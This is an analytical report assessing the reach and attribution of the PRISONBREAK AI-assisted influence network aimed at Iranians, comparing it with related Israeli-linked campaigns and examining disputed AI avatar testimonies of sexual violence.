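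From the first day of the war, some accounts tagged news organisations in their videos, including BBC Persian, Voice of America's Persian service, Manoto and Iran International. Coverage by any of these could have given the network a far bigger audience than it could reach on X. In a survey by the polling group GAMAAN, *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), 43% of respondents named Iran International's television channel as a main source of war news. Fittarelli and colleagues do not report that any outlet used a video because of a tag.

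The operators may also have bought likes and reposts, since the accounts that promoted both the network and @TelAviv_Tehran appeared to do so for money. But Fittarelli and colleagues have no record of a payment.

### What the view counts are worth

The videos of the "8 o'clock cry", the balcony protest of 20 to 22 June, got between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, far more than the network usually got. Fittarelli and colleagues counted nine of these videos, which would make 180,000 to 540,000 views in total. If every view had come from a different person in Iran, the videos would have reached 0.2% to 0.6% of the population. The real share must be smaller, because X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person can account for several views without playing the video.

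Few viewers reacted to the posts. One from 22 June had more than 25,000 views but little engagement. The calls to free Evin's prisoners got almost no views, apart from @KarNiloufar's edited video, which had 46,000.

The fake "Baraye" had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab published its findings, seven weeks after the upload. The network had shared the link in X Communities with over 15,000 members, so at most about 3% of those members watched it there. The view count would not include plays of copies uploaded directly to X. The channel had 287 subscribers despite having so little on it. Ordinary viewers rarely subscribe at a rate of three for every five views, so somebody may have bought the subscribers.

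Low engagement is weak evidence that readers disagreed with the posts, because Iranians who wanted a revolution had good reason not to click "like". During the war, parliament passed a bill increasing the penalties for cooperating with hostile governments, including through media activity. According to Human Rights Watch, Iran executed at least seven men between 16 June and 6 August on accusations of spying for Israel or having links to it. High engagement would also be hard to interpret, because likes can be bought.

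### How many viewers were in Iran

Much of the network's wartime activity happened during an internet shutdown. The table shows this activity alongside traffic levels from the Internet Society, a non-profit that tracks shutdowns.

| Date (2025) | What the network was posting | Iran's internet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Videos of supposed unrest | Fell to about a quarter of normal |
| 20 June | First night of the "8 o'clock cry" | About 3% |
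| 21–22 June | Second and third nights | About a quarter |
| 23 June | Evin videos and calls to free the prisoners | About a quarter |
| 25–26 June | Fake BBC bulletins | Apparently back to normal |

On 20 June the network was therefore asking people to shout from their balconies when hardly any of them could see the request.

Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, kept 1.5 million users connected at the height of Iran's internet shutdown, about a third of its usual number, according to Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025). But the authorities often slowed these connections so much that they could handle only basic text. An Iranian who got through to X might have been able to read the captions on PRISONBREAK's posts but not play the videos.

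View counts keep rising after a post goes up, so some of the 20,000 to 60,000 views may have come from Iranians who returned to X after 25 June, too late to shout or march. Many other viewers were probably Persian speakers abroad, who were not affected by the shutdown. X does not publish where a post's viewers are, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the viewers were in Iran.

GAMAAN found that 51% of respondents got war news mainly from social media, but its *Sources of Information About the 12-Day War* shows that this answer combined X with Telegram and Instagram, so the figure does not show how many relied on X. GAMAAN also recruited people through Psiphon, so its sample probably has a larger share of users of blocked platforms than the population does.

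If the accounts were still active in 2026, they had even fewer potential readers in Iran. January's shutdown lasted 20 days. After the new war began on 28 February, access to the global internet stayed at about 1% of its earlier level, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS (2026). Three months into that shutdown, Dawn reported that most connectivity had returned, though with heavy filtering.

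### The clip that reached a mass audience

The faked blast clip is the only post known to have reached a mass audience. It spread through Israel's foreign minister and large news organisations, several of which later withdrew it. Nobody has published a total for how many people saw it.

That audience was probably not the one the network wanted. Most of the outlets known to have run the clip publish in English or German, while an uprising would have had to come from people in Iran. Alimardani and Gregory write that during the blackout Iranians had to rely almost entirely on state news, which played down the damage from the bombing. When connections returned, they saw Israeli messaging about "precision strikes", which the clip seemed to confirm. The clip may therefore have done more to improve the image of the bombing than to start a revolt, though nobody has measured either effect.

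### Whether anyone acted

Iranians had an opportunity to storm Evin on the afternoon of 23 June. The strikes had destroyed the main entrance and another in the north, and had damaged a building that former prisoners said belonged to the unit responsible for preventing escapes. Most prisoners were still inside more than four hours after the network's first appeal. Human Rights Watch cites two inmates' account that, at around 5 p.m., security forces gave their ward ten minutes to move or be shot.

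A crowd did gather at the prison, but no evidence connects it to the posts. The London Review of Books describes two men who went there that day. Ali Asadollahi, whose sister was an inmate, found heavily armed men on motorbikes sealing off the area and pushing people back. Kayvan Mohtadi, whose wife was inside, saw columns of smoke from his window and drove towards them. Both had an obvious reason to go regardless of the posts. Security officers later demanded that waiting relatives identify themselves and say whom they knew in the prison.

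Mohtadi also saw a few prisoners trying to leave. A guard raised his rifle, but a senior officer stopped him because the men came from the financial crimes ward. "Shoot only if you see political prisoners," the officer said. Anyone who believed the network's claim that "the area is safe" and tried to free a dissident could have got them both killed.

Iran's judiciary said that 75 inmates escaped after the strike and that 27 were still at large in July, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. The Iranian news agency Tasnim (2025) reported that judicial officials denied Israeli media reports of a riot. Broken walls and missing gates are enough to explain the escapes, and no source suggests that outsiders helped.

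People didn't need the network to get the idea of opening the prison either. Alimardani and Gregory write that a contact in Tehran sent them a genuine video of smoke over Evin on 23 June with the message "They are trying to open Evin." He could have got the idea from a post, or from seeing that Israel had bombed a prison full of dissidents.

The effect of the balcony campaign is harder to judge. Some of the clips the network recycled were already online between 15 and 18 June. If they were genuine, people were chanting before the campaign began on 20 June. Nobody has compared the number of chants before and after that date, and the shutdown would have kept most new recordings offline. The effect of the rumours about banks is also hard to judge, because Iranians had reason to withdraw cash during a war, and a government spokesperson said at the time that cyberattacks were disrupting the banks.

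The uprising that the network called for did not happen that summer. Whether opinion shifted depends on which poll one believes:

- Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, reported on landline interviews with 1,000 people in September and October. Attitudes to the regime were not significantly more negative than before the war, and there were signs that people had rallied behind the country.
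- GAMAAN's online poll of about 30,000 people in late September found that support for overthrowing the Islamic Republic had risen six points in a year.

People may hide their opposition from a stranger who phones them at home, while people who use Psiphon are probably more hostile to the government than average. The true level of opposition may well lie between the two results. Even a real rise of six points would be weak evidence that PRISONBREAK had an effect, since Iranians had just lived through a war and its 53 accounts were a tiny part of what they saw and heard.

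Gallagher and colleagues also found that 84% of respondents thought Israel had probably or definitely attacked in the hope of sparking a rebellion. If people already suspected this in June, anonymous accounts urging them to revolt during the bombing would have had trouble seeming spontaneous.

Mass protests did break out that winter. In June 2026, for another GAMAAN survey, *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, Maleki (2026) asked people who had taken part in January what had influenced them. They could choose several answers, and 71% chose dissatisfaction with the Islamic Republic, 62% prices and corruption, and 55% a call to protest from Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Pahlavi's open appeal thus seems to have moved many people. The survey cannot rule out that covert posts did too, because the answers offered did not include them and people cannot report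 an influence they did not recognise.

### Whether AI persuades or only cuts costs

The evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce is stronger than the evidence that it makes propaganda more convincing. In an early experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans articles by real foreign propagandists and articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Both kinds persuaded readers. The GPT-3 articles could be as persuasive as the originals when a person improved the instructions or picked the best results, but the study gave no sign that AI had a special power to persuade.

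In *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied an existing operation: DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Linvill, who later worked on PRISONBREAK, was one of the researchers. The site copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with AI. It then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change. The researchers had 880 Americans read articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

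The rise in output may have had other causes, such as new staff, but the result is consistent with AI letting the site publish more without losing quality. It is less informative about PRISONBREAK's effect on Iranians, because the participants were paid to read text in a quiet setting, while the network had to reach people with videos during a blackout and a bombing campaign.

Cho and Yoon (2026) argue in *Amplification to Synthesis* that AI has changed how such campaigns work, but their comparison is poor evidence about AI, and they did not measure persuasion. They compared posts from the 2016 and 2024 US presidential debates and found that the share of original posts, as opposed to reposts, rose from 59% to 93%. However, the 2016 posts came from known Russian trolls, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection about the election and were presumably written mostly by ordinary users.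 Reposts made up just 0.01% of the 2024 set, which suggests that whoever compiled it had left them out.

The interviews that Daepp and colleagues conducted in Taiwan and India come closer to describing PRISONBREAK's difficulty in finding an audience. People there used AI to save time, work in more languages and avoid detection, but whether anyone saw or cared about the results depended heavily on social context. PRISONBREAK's operators could make three famous singers appear to call for revolution without hiring a musician, but they found only a few hundred listeners on YouTube.

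## What journalists and later investigations found about similar operations

Fittarelli and colleagues compared PRISONBREAK with other campaigns attributed to Israel but cited only one example, a set of online advertisements. Better comparisons have since become public. Journalists have described fake Persian-language accounts run from Israel and a branch of the Mossad that tries to influence Iranians, and French investigators have traced another covert campaign to an Israeli company.

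### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

The closest parallel to PRISONBREAK appears in an investigation that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and its business paper, TheMarker, published in early October 2025, alongside Citizen Lab's report. It describes a large campaign, run from inside Israel, that used fake Iranian personas on X and Instagram to promote Pahlavi and call for the return of the monarchy. The site Noon Post later published the investigation in Arabic as *عودة الشاه*, or "The Return of the Shah" (Megiddo, 2026).

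Five people with direct knowledge of the project said it had recruited native Persian speakers. Three of them linked it to the pro-Pahlavi accounts because they had seen the network spreading messages in Pahlavi's favour. The operators used AI to draft messages, produce content and promote their main themes. The work began after the Gaza war broke out in October 2023, as part of a wider Israeli effort that also included campaigns in English and German.

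Public money reached the project through a private body that receives government support and paid for the work. The project hired outside suppliers that can also sell their services to other clients. Megiddo does not name the body or the suppliers, or identify any official who approved the campaign.

Gila Gamliel, now Israel's science minister, openly posted an AI-generated video called "Next Year in a Free Tehran" on social media. According to Israel National News, it shows Netanyahu and his wife walking arm in arm through Tehran, with similar scenes of Gamliel, Pahlavi and their spouses. Gamliel had hosted Pahlavi in Israel in 2023, when she was intelligence minister. The video got far more views than most of her posts, and the accounts promoting it helped two independent Israeli researchers, Nitzan Yasur and Gil Feldman, find a network that shared only material about Iran.

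Two of Megiddo's sources said the project had tried to boost Gamliel's posts. Two also said that some participants resented the pressure to promote a minister with an operation that taxpayers were indirectly funding. Such resentment would explain why insiders talked to a newspaper, though it can also lead people to exaggerate.

Some of the evidence is independent of these sources. Many of the accounts date from 2022, and more than 100 were created at the same time in June 2025, during the Twelve-Day War. One researcher found nearly 1,000 suspected fake accounts promoting Pahlavi, but not all of them belonged to this campaign, so the campaign's size is unknown.

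Noon Post's version contains no reply from Pahlavi, Gamliel or the Israeli government. It quotes Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, who considered Israel's public embrace of Pahlavi a mistake. He thought this supported Khamenei's claim that Israel and the United States wanted to turn Iran back into a dependent monarchy.

### Whether the two networks were connected

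Megiddo treats PRISONBREAK and the network that promoted Gamliel as different sets of accounts. Some summaries missed this distinction. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded an influence campaign* (2025) treats the two as one, and Dawn calls the investigations "parallel" but writes as if both had found accounts promoting Pahlavi. IBTimes UK comes closest to Megiddo's distinction with the phrase "separate but linked".

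The link between PRISONBREAK and the pro-Pahlavi network is thin. People familiar with Israel's Persian-language campaigns told the newspapers that some PRISONBREAK accounts showed signs of having joined the campaign for Pahlavi. The accounts occasionally used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi, shared his pictures and speeches, and called for the monarchy's return. The pro-Pahlavi network also carried posts similar to PRISONBREAK's appeals to free the prisoners at Evin.

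All of this is public behaviour that anyone could have copied. A monarchist group in exile, probably the most plausible suspect other than Israel, would also have used that hashtag and shared those speeches, so the signs of a link do little to show which of the two was responsible. If an insider had said that the same staff ran both networks, the article would have come close to settling who was behind PRISONBREAK.

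At least 41 of the 53 PRISONBREAK accounts predate the Gaza war, and therefore the project that the sources describe, so PRISONBREAK may have come from a different programme. But many of the pro-Pahlavi accounts also predate that project, so its managers seem to have acquired older accounts, perhaps by buying them.

The two investigations are also not fully independent. The newspapers began looking into Persian-language campaigns after Citizen Lab's researchers gave them information. They spent several weeks checking Citizen Lab's findings themselves, but they rely on Citizen Lab's argument about timing to attribute PRISONBREAK to Israel. The insiders provide new evidence only about the campaign for Pahlavi.

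Megiddo adds to what is known about PRISONBREAK. The 11:52 post about explosions at Evin apparently came before the first reports in the Iranian media. Operators outside Tehran would therefore have needed another source, which could equally have been advance knowledge or a resident's message on Telegram.

The article also reports that the network had links to about ten Telegram groups on subjects such as corruption and the water crisis. One persona, supposedly an Iranian woman, ran an Instagram page and a Telegram group that invited real women to share their stories in a "safe space". Any woman who did so was telling an unknown operator things that could get her arrested. The operators could also use the group to collect names, which removes one objection to the unlikely theory that Iran ran the network as a trap.

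### Later reports about accounts promoting Pahlavi

More reports followed, several of them from outlets with ties to governments in the region. Al Jazeera's *Network linked to Israel pushes to shape external Iran protest narrative* (2026) examined the hashtag #FreeThePersianPeople during the winter protests and described a coordinated campaign by Israeli officials and suspicious accounts. Al Jazeera receives funding from Qatar, which Israel had bombed four months earlier. Officials who use a hashtag under their own names are campaigning openly, so the claim that the campaign was partly covert depends on the suspicious accounts.

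*Manufacturing opposition*, published by Egypt's state-owned Ahram Online, summarises a study of who follows whom among 53,000 accounts. The study sorted the accounts into seven communities, including a monarchist core, and reported that fake personas were used to make support for Pahlavi look widespread. It found that 48.3% of the accounts had fewer than 100 followers and that 46.3% were created in 2021 or 2022.

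Those figures are poor evidence of fakery. Most people have few followers, and many Iranians had reason to join Twitter during the 2022 protests. Real political factions also form clusters, because people follow those they agree with. The study describes a decentralised pattern of leadership that makes attribution harder, so it gives little support to the idea that Israel ran these accounts.

In November 2026 Press TV reported further claims about fake accounts promoting Pahlavi and Netanyahu. Press TV is Iranian state media, and Iran's government benefits if people believe that Israel invented the Iranian opposition. The report therefore adds evidence only if the research behind it is sound in its own right. GAMAAN's survey of the January protesters showed that Pahlavi also has real supporters.

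### The recruitment advertisements

The advertisements that Citizen Lab cited were meant to recruit spies and defectors. Jack Poulson and Lee Fang described them in September 2025 in *Digital fragments unveil online campaign to flip Iranian nuclear scientists*. Poulson and Fang relied mainly on Google's public advertising records, which show who placed an advertisement and where it ran.

The records list five Persian-language advertisements that ran in at least 19 countries. Some led to recruitment pages in the Mossad's name, while others offered tax-free jobs at consulting firms that apparently did not exist. During the Twelve-Day War, one sent people straight to the Mossad's official recruitment form and advised them to turn on a VPN first. Germany was the only country where all five ran, which suggested to Poulson that relatives of Iranian nuclear engineers living there were a major target.

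Google names the advertiser as a production company owned by Desi Banks, a comedian in Atlanta with no public record of interest in the Middle East. Banks did not answer Poulson's questions. ScheerPost's *New Mossad recruitment ads exploit Iran's unrest with help from US comedian* (2026) raised the possibility that someone acting for Israeli intelligence had deceived him. The company named in Google's data is probably not the organisation behind the advertisements.

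The advertisement showing an infant led to a form used by a campaign called Blue Message. Since June 2024, Blue Message had been inviting employees of Iran's security agencies and nuclear sites to work with Israel. It also made a short film in which an engineer named Amir defects to give his newborn child a better life.

Some X users suspected that Blue Message was an Iranian trap. That seems unlikely, because in June 2025 it told volunteers they could use the Mossad's own contact form, and Iranian counter-intelligence would be unlikely to send would-be spies to the real Mossad. But anyone can link to a public website, and nobody has confirmed who runs the campaign. The attribution of Citizen Lab's only example of a similar Israeli operation is therefore also uncertain.

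Blue Message does not seem to have found much of an audience either. In July 2025 it asked its Telegram followers to guess how many people had made contact since the war. The question got 804 views and 117 answers. In a similar poll it ran on X, most respondents chose "no one".

### The Mossad's own influence branch

*Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), an article in the newspaper Israel Hayom, contains the clearest statement that an Israeli agency uses fake accounts against Iran's government. It is based on unnamed sources and an interview with "O.", who founded the Mossad's influence branch in 2021 and had left it three months before. The branch had a mandate to work on Iran and Lebanon.

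Ilnai writes that it built a "poison machine" of fictitious social media accounts to undermine the Iranian government. It also cultivated real influencers, some of them inside Iran, and created others with AI. One source said the Mossad had been trying to influence young people and supporters of Pahlavi.

This closely resembles PRISONBREAK, but the article does not mention the network or name any fake account. It describes the poison machine as preparation for the 2026 war and dates the AI influencers to the months after June 2025, by which time PRISONBREAK was already active. The branch already existed in 2023, when the PRISONBREAK accounts were created, so it could have created them. According to O., on the first day of the Twelve-Day War the branch released blurred photographs of Mossad agents inside Iran to make the government look less powerful.

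The article is less clear about motive. It says that regime change was not one of the Mossad's objectives in June 2025, although PRISONBREAK called for an uprising from the first days of that war. Elsewhere, it says that the Mossad's gamble on regime change was already visible in the same operation. Perhaps the influence branch adopted that goal before the rest of the organisation, since O. describes having to persuade colleagues that overthrowing the government was possible.

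O. also had reasons to exaggerate. The Mossad was under heavy criticism because the Iranian government had survived the 2026 war, and stories about the agency's hidden influence might make Iranian officials distrust each other. One of the article's examples is also open to doubt. The Mossad is said to have forced the minister Rostam Ghasemi out of office in 2022 by leaking a genuine photograph of him embracing a woman without a hijab. Iran officially attributed his resignation to ill health, and he reportedly died of cancer a few months later.

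Promoting Pahlavi online did not necessarily mean planning to put him in power. Ynet reports that former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was a leading candidate in Israel's plans for who would head Iran after the 2026 war, although Israel also required its Kurdish allies to carry the monarchy's flag. The same article says Israel's Military Intelligence warned that Iran would immediately shut down the internet, making a revolution much harder to coordinate. PRISONBREAK had run into that problem in June 2025.

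Ynet assumes that the Mossad's influence branch did everything it could to help the protests that began in December 2025. Ilnai's source says the Mossad had no connection to their outbreak, which took it by surprise. Both could be true if the branch started helping only after the protests were under way.

### BlackCore and the French elections

The 2026 findings about BlackCore concern targets other than Iran. Viginum, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, investigated a smear campaign against candidates of the left-wing party La France Insoumise before the March 2026 municipal elections. The technical report came out on 11 June, according to the French research institute IRIS (2026).

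The investigators had far better technical evidence than Citizen Lab had for PRISONBREAK. Four websites, all created between 9 and 19 February, shared features such as an IP address and image metadata. A commercial service hid the sites' real address, but Viginum found it by sending a request that the sites' software answered automatically. One site's metadata contained Hebrew characters, and a TikTok account promoting the campaign was located in Israel. Someone also uploaded a screenshot of what was probably the site administrator's desktop, apparently by mistake.

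The operators invented an Islamist group that praised one of the fake websites and a Catholic nationalist association that warned against it. They also used hundreds of inauthentic Facebook pages and accounts, but few people noticed the campaign.

The French service blames BlackCore more firmly in some parts of its report than in others. One section heading says the campaigns "probably" came from an Israeli company. The summary says only that BlackCore's methods resemble those used in France, and that the investigators could not determine the operators' exact role.

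According to News Times' *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* (2026), Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the investigation had not identified "the sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist". France asked Israel to explain and to help find whoever was responsible. Brillant said the same methods also appeared to have been used in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York.

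*BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire*, which Citizen Lab published in September 2026, describes how the company builds fake profiles, amplifies content and reports results to clients. Fittarelli and Scott, who had worked on PRISONBREAK, were among the researchers.

### How much this strengthens the case against Israel

The investigations got stuck at different points:

| Operation | What outsiders can check | What depends on somebody's word | What is still unknown |
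|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK | Posts, times and creation dates | Bulk figures from Clemson's data | The operator and the client |
| Campaign for Pahlavi | Posts and creation dates | Staffing and funding, from anonymous insiders | The names of the private funder and suppliers |
| Recruitment advertisements | Google's record of the advertiser and countries | Very little | Who commissioned the advertiser |
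| The Mossad's fake accounts | Nothing, because no account is named | Their existence, from O. and unnamed sources | Which accounts they were |
| Campaign against French candidates | Websites and metadata | Parts of the link to BlackCore | The client |

Insiders can explain who hired the staff and where the money came from, but readers cannot question an anonymous source or see the contracts. Readers can check archived posts themselves, but these don't show who paid for them. Investigators would need both kinds of evidence about the same accounts to settle who ran PRISONBREAK.

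The findings make Israeli responsibility more likely, mainly because they show that people in Israel with government support were willing to run this kind of operation. The campaign for Pahlavi is a much better comparison to PRISONBREAK than the recruitment advertisements are, because it also used fake Iranian personas and AI on the same platform during the same war.

How far this should change a reader's mind depends on what they believed before. If Israel ran PRISONBREAK, it was certainly willing to use fake Iranians to undermine the government in Tehran. But it might have been willing to do so even if somebody else ran PRISONBREAK. Suppose a reader had put the chance of that at 50% and thought the odds of Israeli responsibility were three to one. Learning that Israel does run such operations would double the odds to six to one, raising the probability from 75% to about 86%. A reader who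 had always assumed that Israel did this sort of thing should barely change their estimate. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Citizen Lab proposed that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, ran PRISONBREAK. A private funder with state support paid for the campaign for Pahlavi, which used outside suppliers and whose staff complained about having to promote a minister. If PRISONBREAK was arranged similarly, public money may have helped pay for it without any agency closely supervising the work.

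## Generative AI for Good and its videos of Iranian women describing sexual assault

Generative AI for Good is a consultancy in Tel Aviv that makes videos in which AI-generated faces speak the words of survivors of sexual violence in war. Its founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, promotes the work under her own name. Citizen Lab's report on PRISONBREAK does not mention Generative AI for Good, and no evidence found so far connects the consultancy to the network. In April 2026 critics accused the consultancy of inventing Iranian rape victims to build support for a war.

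These videos are AI avatar testimony, in which a generated face stands in for a witness whose identity stays secret. The consultancy openly says the faces are synthetic, and the dispute is over whether the accounts come from real women.

### Partners and money

The consultancy launched its series of testimonies, Hearing Their Voices, at the UN's offices in Geneva on 9 December 2025. UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, organised the event with the consultancy and the Kigali Genocide Memorial in Rwanda, according to its concept note, *AI for Peace* (2025). The note also lists about 20 co-sponsors, including Microsoft and the charity Save Ukraine. Co-sponsoring the 90-minute event does not mean that they paid for the videos or checked them. The organisers listed awareness, partnerships and better storytelling among the outcomes they hoped for, but not verification.

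ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, gave the project free access to its technology, as Leibowitz explains in *ElevenLabs partnership with Generative AI for Good launched at United Nations*. None of these descriptions includes the source of the consultancy's money.

*Exposed*, an article by the Palestinian outlet Quds News Network, alleges that the founder has collaborated with Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, the Anti-Defamation League (an American Jewish organisation) and networks linked to the Israeli intelligence unit 8200. It cites no contract or payment. Such work would fit the founder's public views, but even a government contract would not show that anyone had invented a witness.

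### From murdered women to survivors of war

Mlamdovsky Somech's first well-known project was Listen to My Voice, which she describes as an AI-based media campaign against domestic violence. It animated pictures of women whose partners had murdered them, so that they seemed to tell their own stories. In CTech's *Generative AI for Good* (2025), she said the campaign had gone viral and reached the UN and NATO. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the consultancy turned to what CTech calls "the Jewish and Israeli narrative". In one project, it spoke in English and German for two children whom Hamas was holding in Gaza.

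The murdered women and captive children could not approve what their avatars said, so other people had to write or assemble the words, however carefully. Hearing Their Voices is presented as testimony that living survivors supplied themselves, although UNITAR's concept note makes this slightly less clear by including people silenced by "death" among the survivors to whom the event would give a voice. A viewer who knows the earlier work could reasonably ask whether a living survivor supplied the words they are hearing.

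The founder has also argued openly for using AI in Israel's interest. Mlamdovsky Somech, in *Generative AI called up for duty*, a column from the Gaza war, praised volunteers who used AI to make pro-Israel videos and wrote of its role in "the battle for consciousness". In Mlamdovsky Somech's *Generative AI* she called the technology "both a shield and a sword for Israel" that could counter disinformation and generate positive narratives. (Quds News Network quotes that column's opening, about rewriting history at the touch of a button, in a way that makes it look like an ambition. In context it is a warning about propaganda from states such as Iran and Russia.)

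### How the videos are made

According to the project, its team uses AI-generated faces to present survivors' testimony. The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, reported that the films launched in Geneva also include footage from conflict areas, and that synthetic voices deliver the testimony in English while keeping the original tone. The organisers said they kept the woman's real voice in the Iranian testimony released in March 2026.

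The project's partners do not say which program makes the faces. Usually, the user supplies a picture and a sound recording, and a model animates the mouth, eyes and head to match the sound. D-ID, an Israeli company that Mlamdovsky Somech has worked with, sells a tool that does this from a single still image. It may or may not have supplied the software for these videos.

Viewers judge a witness partly by her face, and in these videos software generates the expressions. The avatar may not look away or weep where the survivor did in her interview, and it may look distressed when she was calm. If the video also uses a synthetic English voice, a model generates the pauses and emphasis too. Mlamdovsky Somech told The JC that the team keeps the result "as close to the real deal as possible", which leaves open how much the team cuts or rearranges.

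Keeping the real voice preserves more of the testimony but protects the witness less, because a relative or an interrogator might recognise it. The story itself can also identify her, so Leibowitz overstates the protection in writing that AI voices eliminate the risk of recognition. Men who had held a particular group of women for a week could guess who was speaking from the account alone.

Labelling is another weak point. Mlamdovsky Somech told CTech it was very important that audiences know "what is fake, what is not". News coverage of the Iranian testimony disclosed that the face was generated, but that doesn't help someone who comes across a short clip on X. Neither the coverage nor the critics' articles say whether the video itself carries an AI label.

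### Maral's testimony

On 9 March 2026 the consultancy and Iran House, which supports survivors of trauma and political violence, released the testimony of a woman they call Maral. Kayhan Life, a news site for the Iranian diaspora, describes it in *‘I Am Not Afraid’* (2026) as one of the first public accounts by a survivor of the January crackdown.

Maral recalls intense gunfire, her arrest and a journey in a van. She says her captors took detainees into a room in groups of seven or eight and that men raped the women there. According to her, the assaults continued for a week, and some of the men justified them by calling the women "war booty". She says she attempted suicide twice after her release.

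Maral said the men who attacked her spoke Arabic and included Afghans as well as Iranians. She later came to believe that they belonged to the Fatemiyoun, a militia that Iran recruited among Afghans to fight in Syria. Most Afghans speak Dari, a form of Persian, or Pashto. Arabic speakers would more likely belong to an Iraqi militia, although Fatemiyoun fighters could have picked up some Arabic in Syria. A traumatised woman might easily misidentify her attackers, and the mismatch does little to discredit the rest of her account. But a careful interviewer would have asked why she thought they were Fatemiyoun, and Kayhan Life does not report an answer.

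The organisers planned to highlight the testimony at a side event of the UN Commission on the Status of Women in New York. DuCharme describes the event from the audience in *Voices of Iranian Women and Other Reflections from CSW70*. Iranian women now living in the United States and Canada spoke in person, and one described being shot in the eye at a 2022 protest. DuCharme does not mention Maral's video. The panelists were safe enough abroad to show their faces, so anyone in the room could question them.

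### The accusations of April 2026

The dispute spread on 21 April, when an X user wrote that an "Israeli-linked project" was making AI portrayals of Iranian "victims" (the user's quotation marks) to stir support for regime change. In the post, which IBTimes UK embedded in its article, the user said the project had held a conference in New York the previous week. The Commission on the Status of Women had met in March, so the user either meant another event or had the date wrong. Also on 21 April, President Trump shared a post about eight detained Iranian women. Some critics and Quds News Network treated the two stories as one, though Quds acknowledged that the consultancy might have had nothing to do with Trump's post.

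Quds News Network introduced its article by claiming that the testimonies came from "entirely imagined women", but it did not show that any witness was invented. The main text makes the weaker claim that outsiders cannot check the testimonies. That is a good reason to withhold belief, but outsiders would be equally unable to check the testimony of a real woman in hiding.

In *Three Recent Examples of AI Being Used for Empire Propaganda*, the anti-war commentator Johnstone (2026) wrote that people should treat such videos from an Israeli company as deceitful propaganda "until proven otherwise". She relied on an article in The Canary, a left-wing British site, that had looked into the consultancy's staff.

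Some of that case is weak. The Canary pointed out that a marketing manager had served in the Israeli military's "Psychotechnical Headquarter", but the army's psychotechnical staff test and interview recruits to decide where they should serve. Johnstone also objected that the creative director promotes a "discredited narrative" of mass rape on 7 October. In March 2024 Pramila Patten, the UN's envoy on sexual violence in conflict, found reasonable grounds to believe that rapes and gang rapes took place that day in several locations. She also found that at least two widely repeated allegations were unfounded, so caution about individual stories was justified.

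The founder's own columns are better evidence for the critics. She wanted AI to help Israel win arguments, and her company released Maral's testimony nine days after Israel and the United States began bombing Iran. The UN meeting may explain the date just as well, and the series also covers Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Israel and Rwanda. Still, she probably knew that an account of rape by Iranian forces would be useful to her government during that war.

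Maral's account could still be true. Alimardani, writing about Trump's post, uses "propaganda" for real cases packaged with synthetic or unverified material to serve a political agenda. Maral's video could be propaganda in that sense.

The consultancy does not appear to have answered the accusations directly. Johnstone and Quds News Network do not report asking it for comment. The Canary quoted the consultancy's claim to help survivors testify "in their real voice, without revealing their identity", but this seems to be the project's general description of its work, not a reply.

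### Whether anyone has checked the witness

Alimardani distinguishes using AI to enhance a photograph of a real person from using it to generate someone who does not exist. She writes that the difference matters because it determines whether a picture has "any relationship to a verifiable life". Avatar testimony fits neither category neatly. The face is generated, but the words are supposed to come from a particular woman, so examining the picture cannot show whether she exists. A deepfake detector that flagged Maral's face would only confirm that it was AI-generated, which the organisers had already said.

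The evidence that she exists is the word of the two organisations that released the video. Kayhan Life attributes the account to Maral and the organisers and mentions no outside check. SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), which announces an award for the series, states that the team collected all the testimonies ethically and with informed consent, but not who established this or how. According to The JC, survivors can also share their stories through the consultancy's website. This makes it easier for frightened people to come forward, but the team then needs a way to confirm who they are.

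Maral probably exists. Iran House works with survivors, and the project would be taking a serious risk by inventing one when it could look for real ones. Her account also includes awkward details, such as the Arabic-speaking men, that a scriptwriter might have tidied up. None of this is strong evidence, since a good scriptwriter could add such details deliberately. Even if she exists, her account may not be entirely accurate.

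An independent investigator could check much of this without publishing her name. They would need to:

- speak to her directly, and hear the original recording to compare it with the finished video
- find out when and where she disappeared, and ask relatives or anyone who treated her what they knew at the time
- look for other women held in the same place, and interview them separately.

The investigator could then publish the method and a judgement. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt what they record and control the identifying data attached to it. If Maral had recorded herself with one of them, the project could later show a court or a UN body that nobody had altered the original file. It could also use the recording to answer the charge that the consultancy wrote her words, though the recording would not prove that she was telling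 the truth.

### Independent evidence of sexual violence in Iranian custody

Other investigators, using evidence independent of this project, have established that Iranian security forces rape detainees. Most of that evidence comes from the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022–23. In December 2023 Amnesty International published the accounts of 45 survivors, including women, men and children. Security agents had raped 16 of them, six in gang rapes by up to ten men. The agents came from the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia, the Intelligence Ministry and the police.

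Human Rights Watch reported in April 2024 on abuses against ten detainees from Kurdish, Baluch and Azeri regions. A Kurdish woman said two men raped her while a female agent held her down.

In March 2024, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity during the crackdown, including rape and other sexual violence. Iran rejected the findings as biased. The mission later applied the same standard when it investigated the bombing of Evin.

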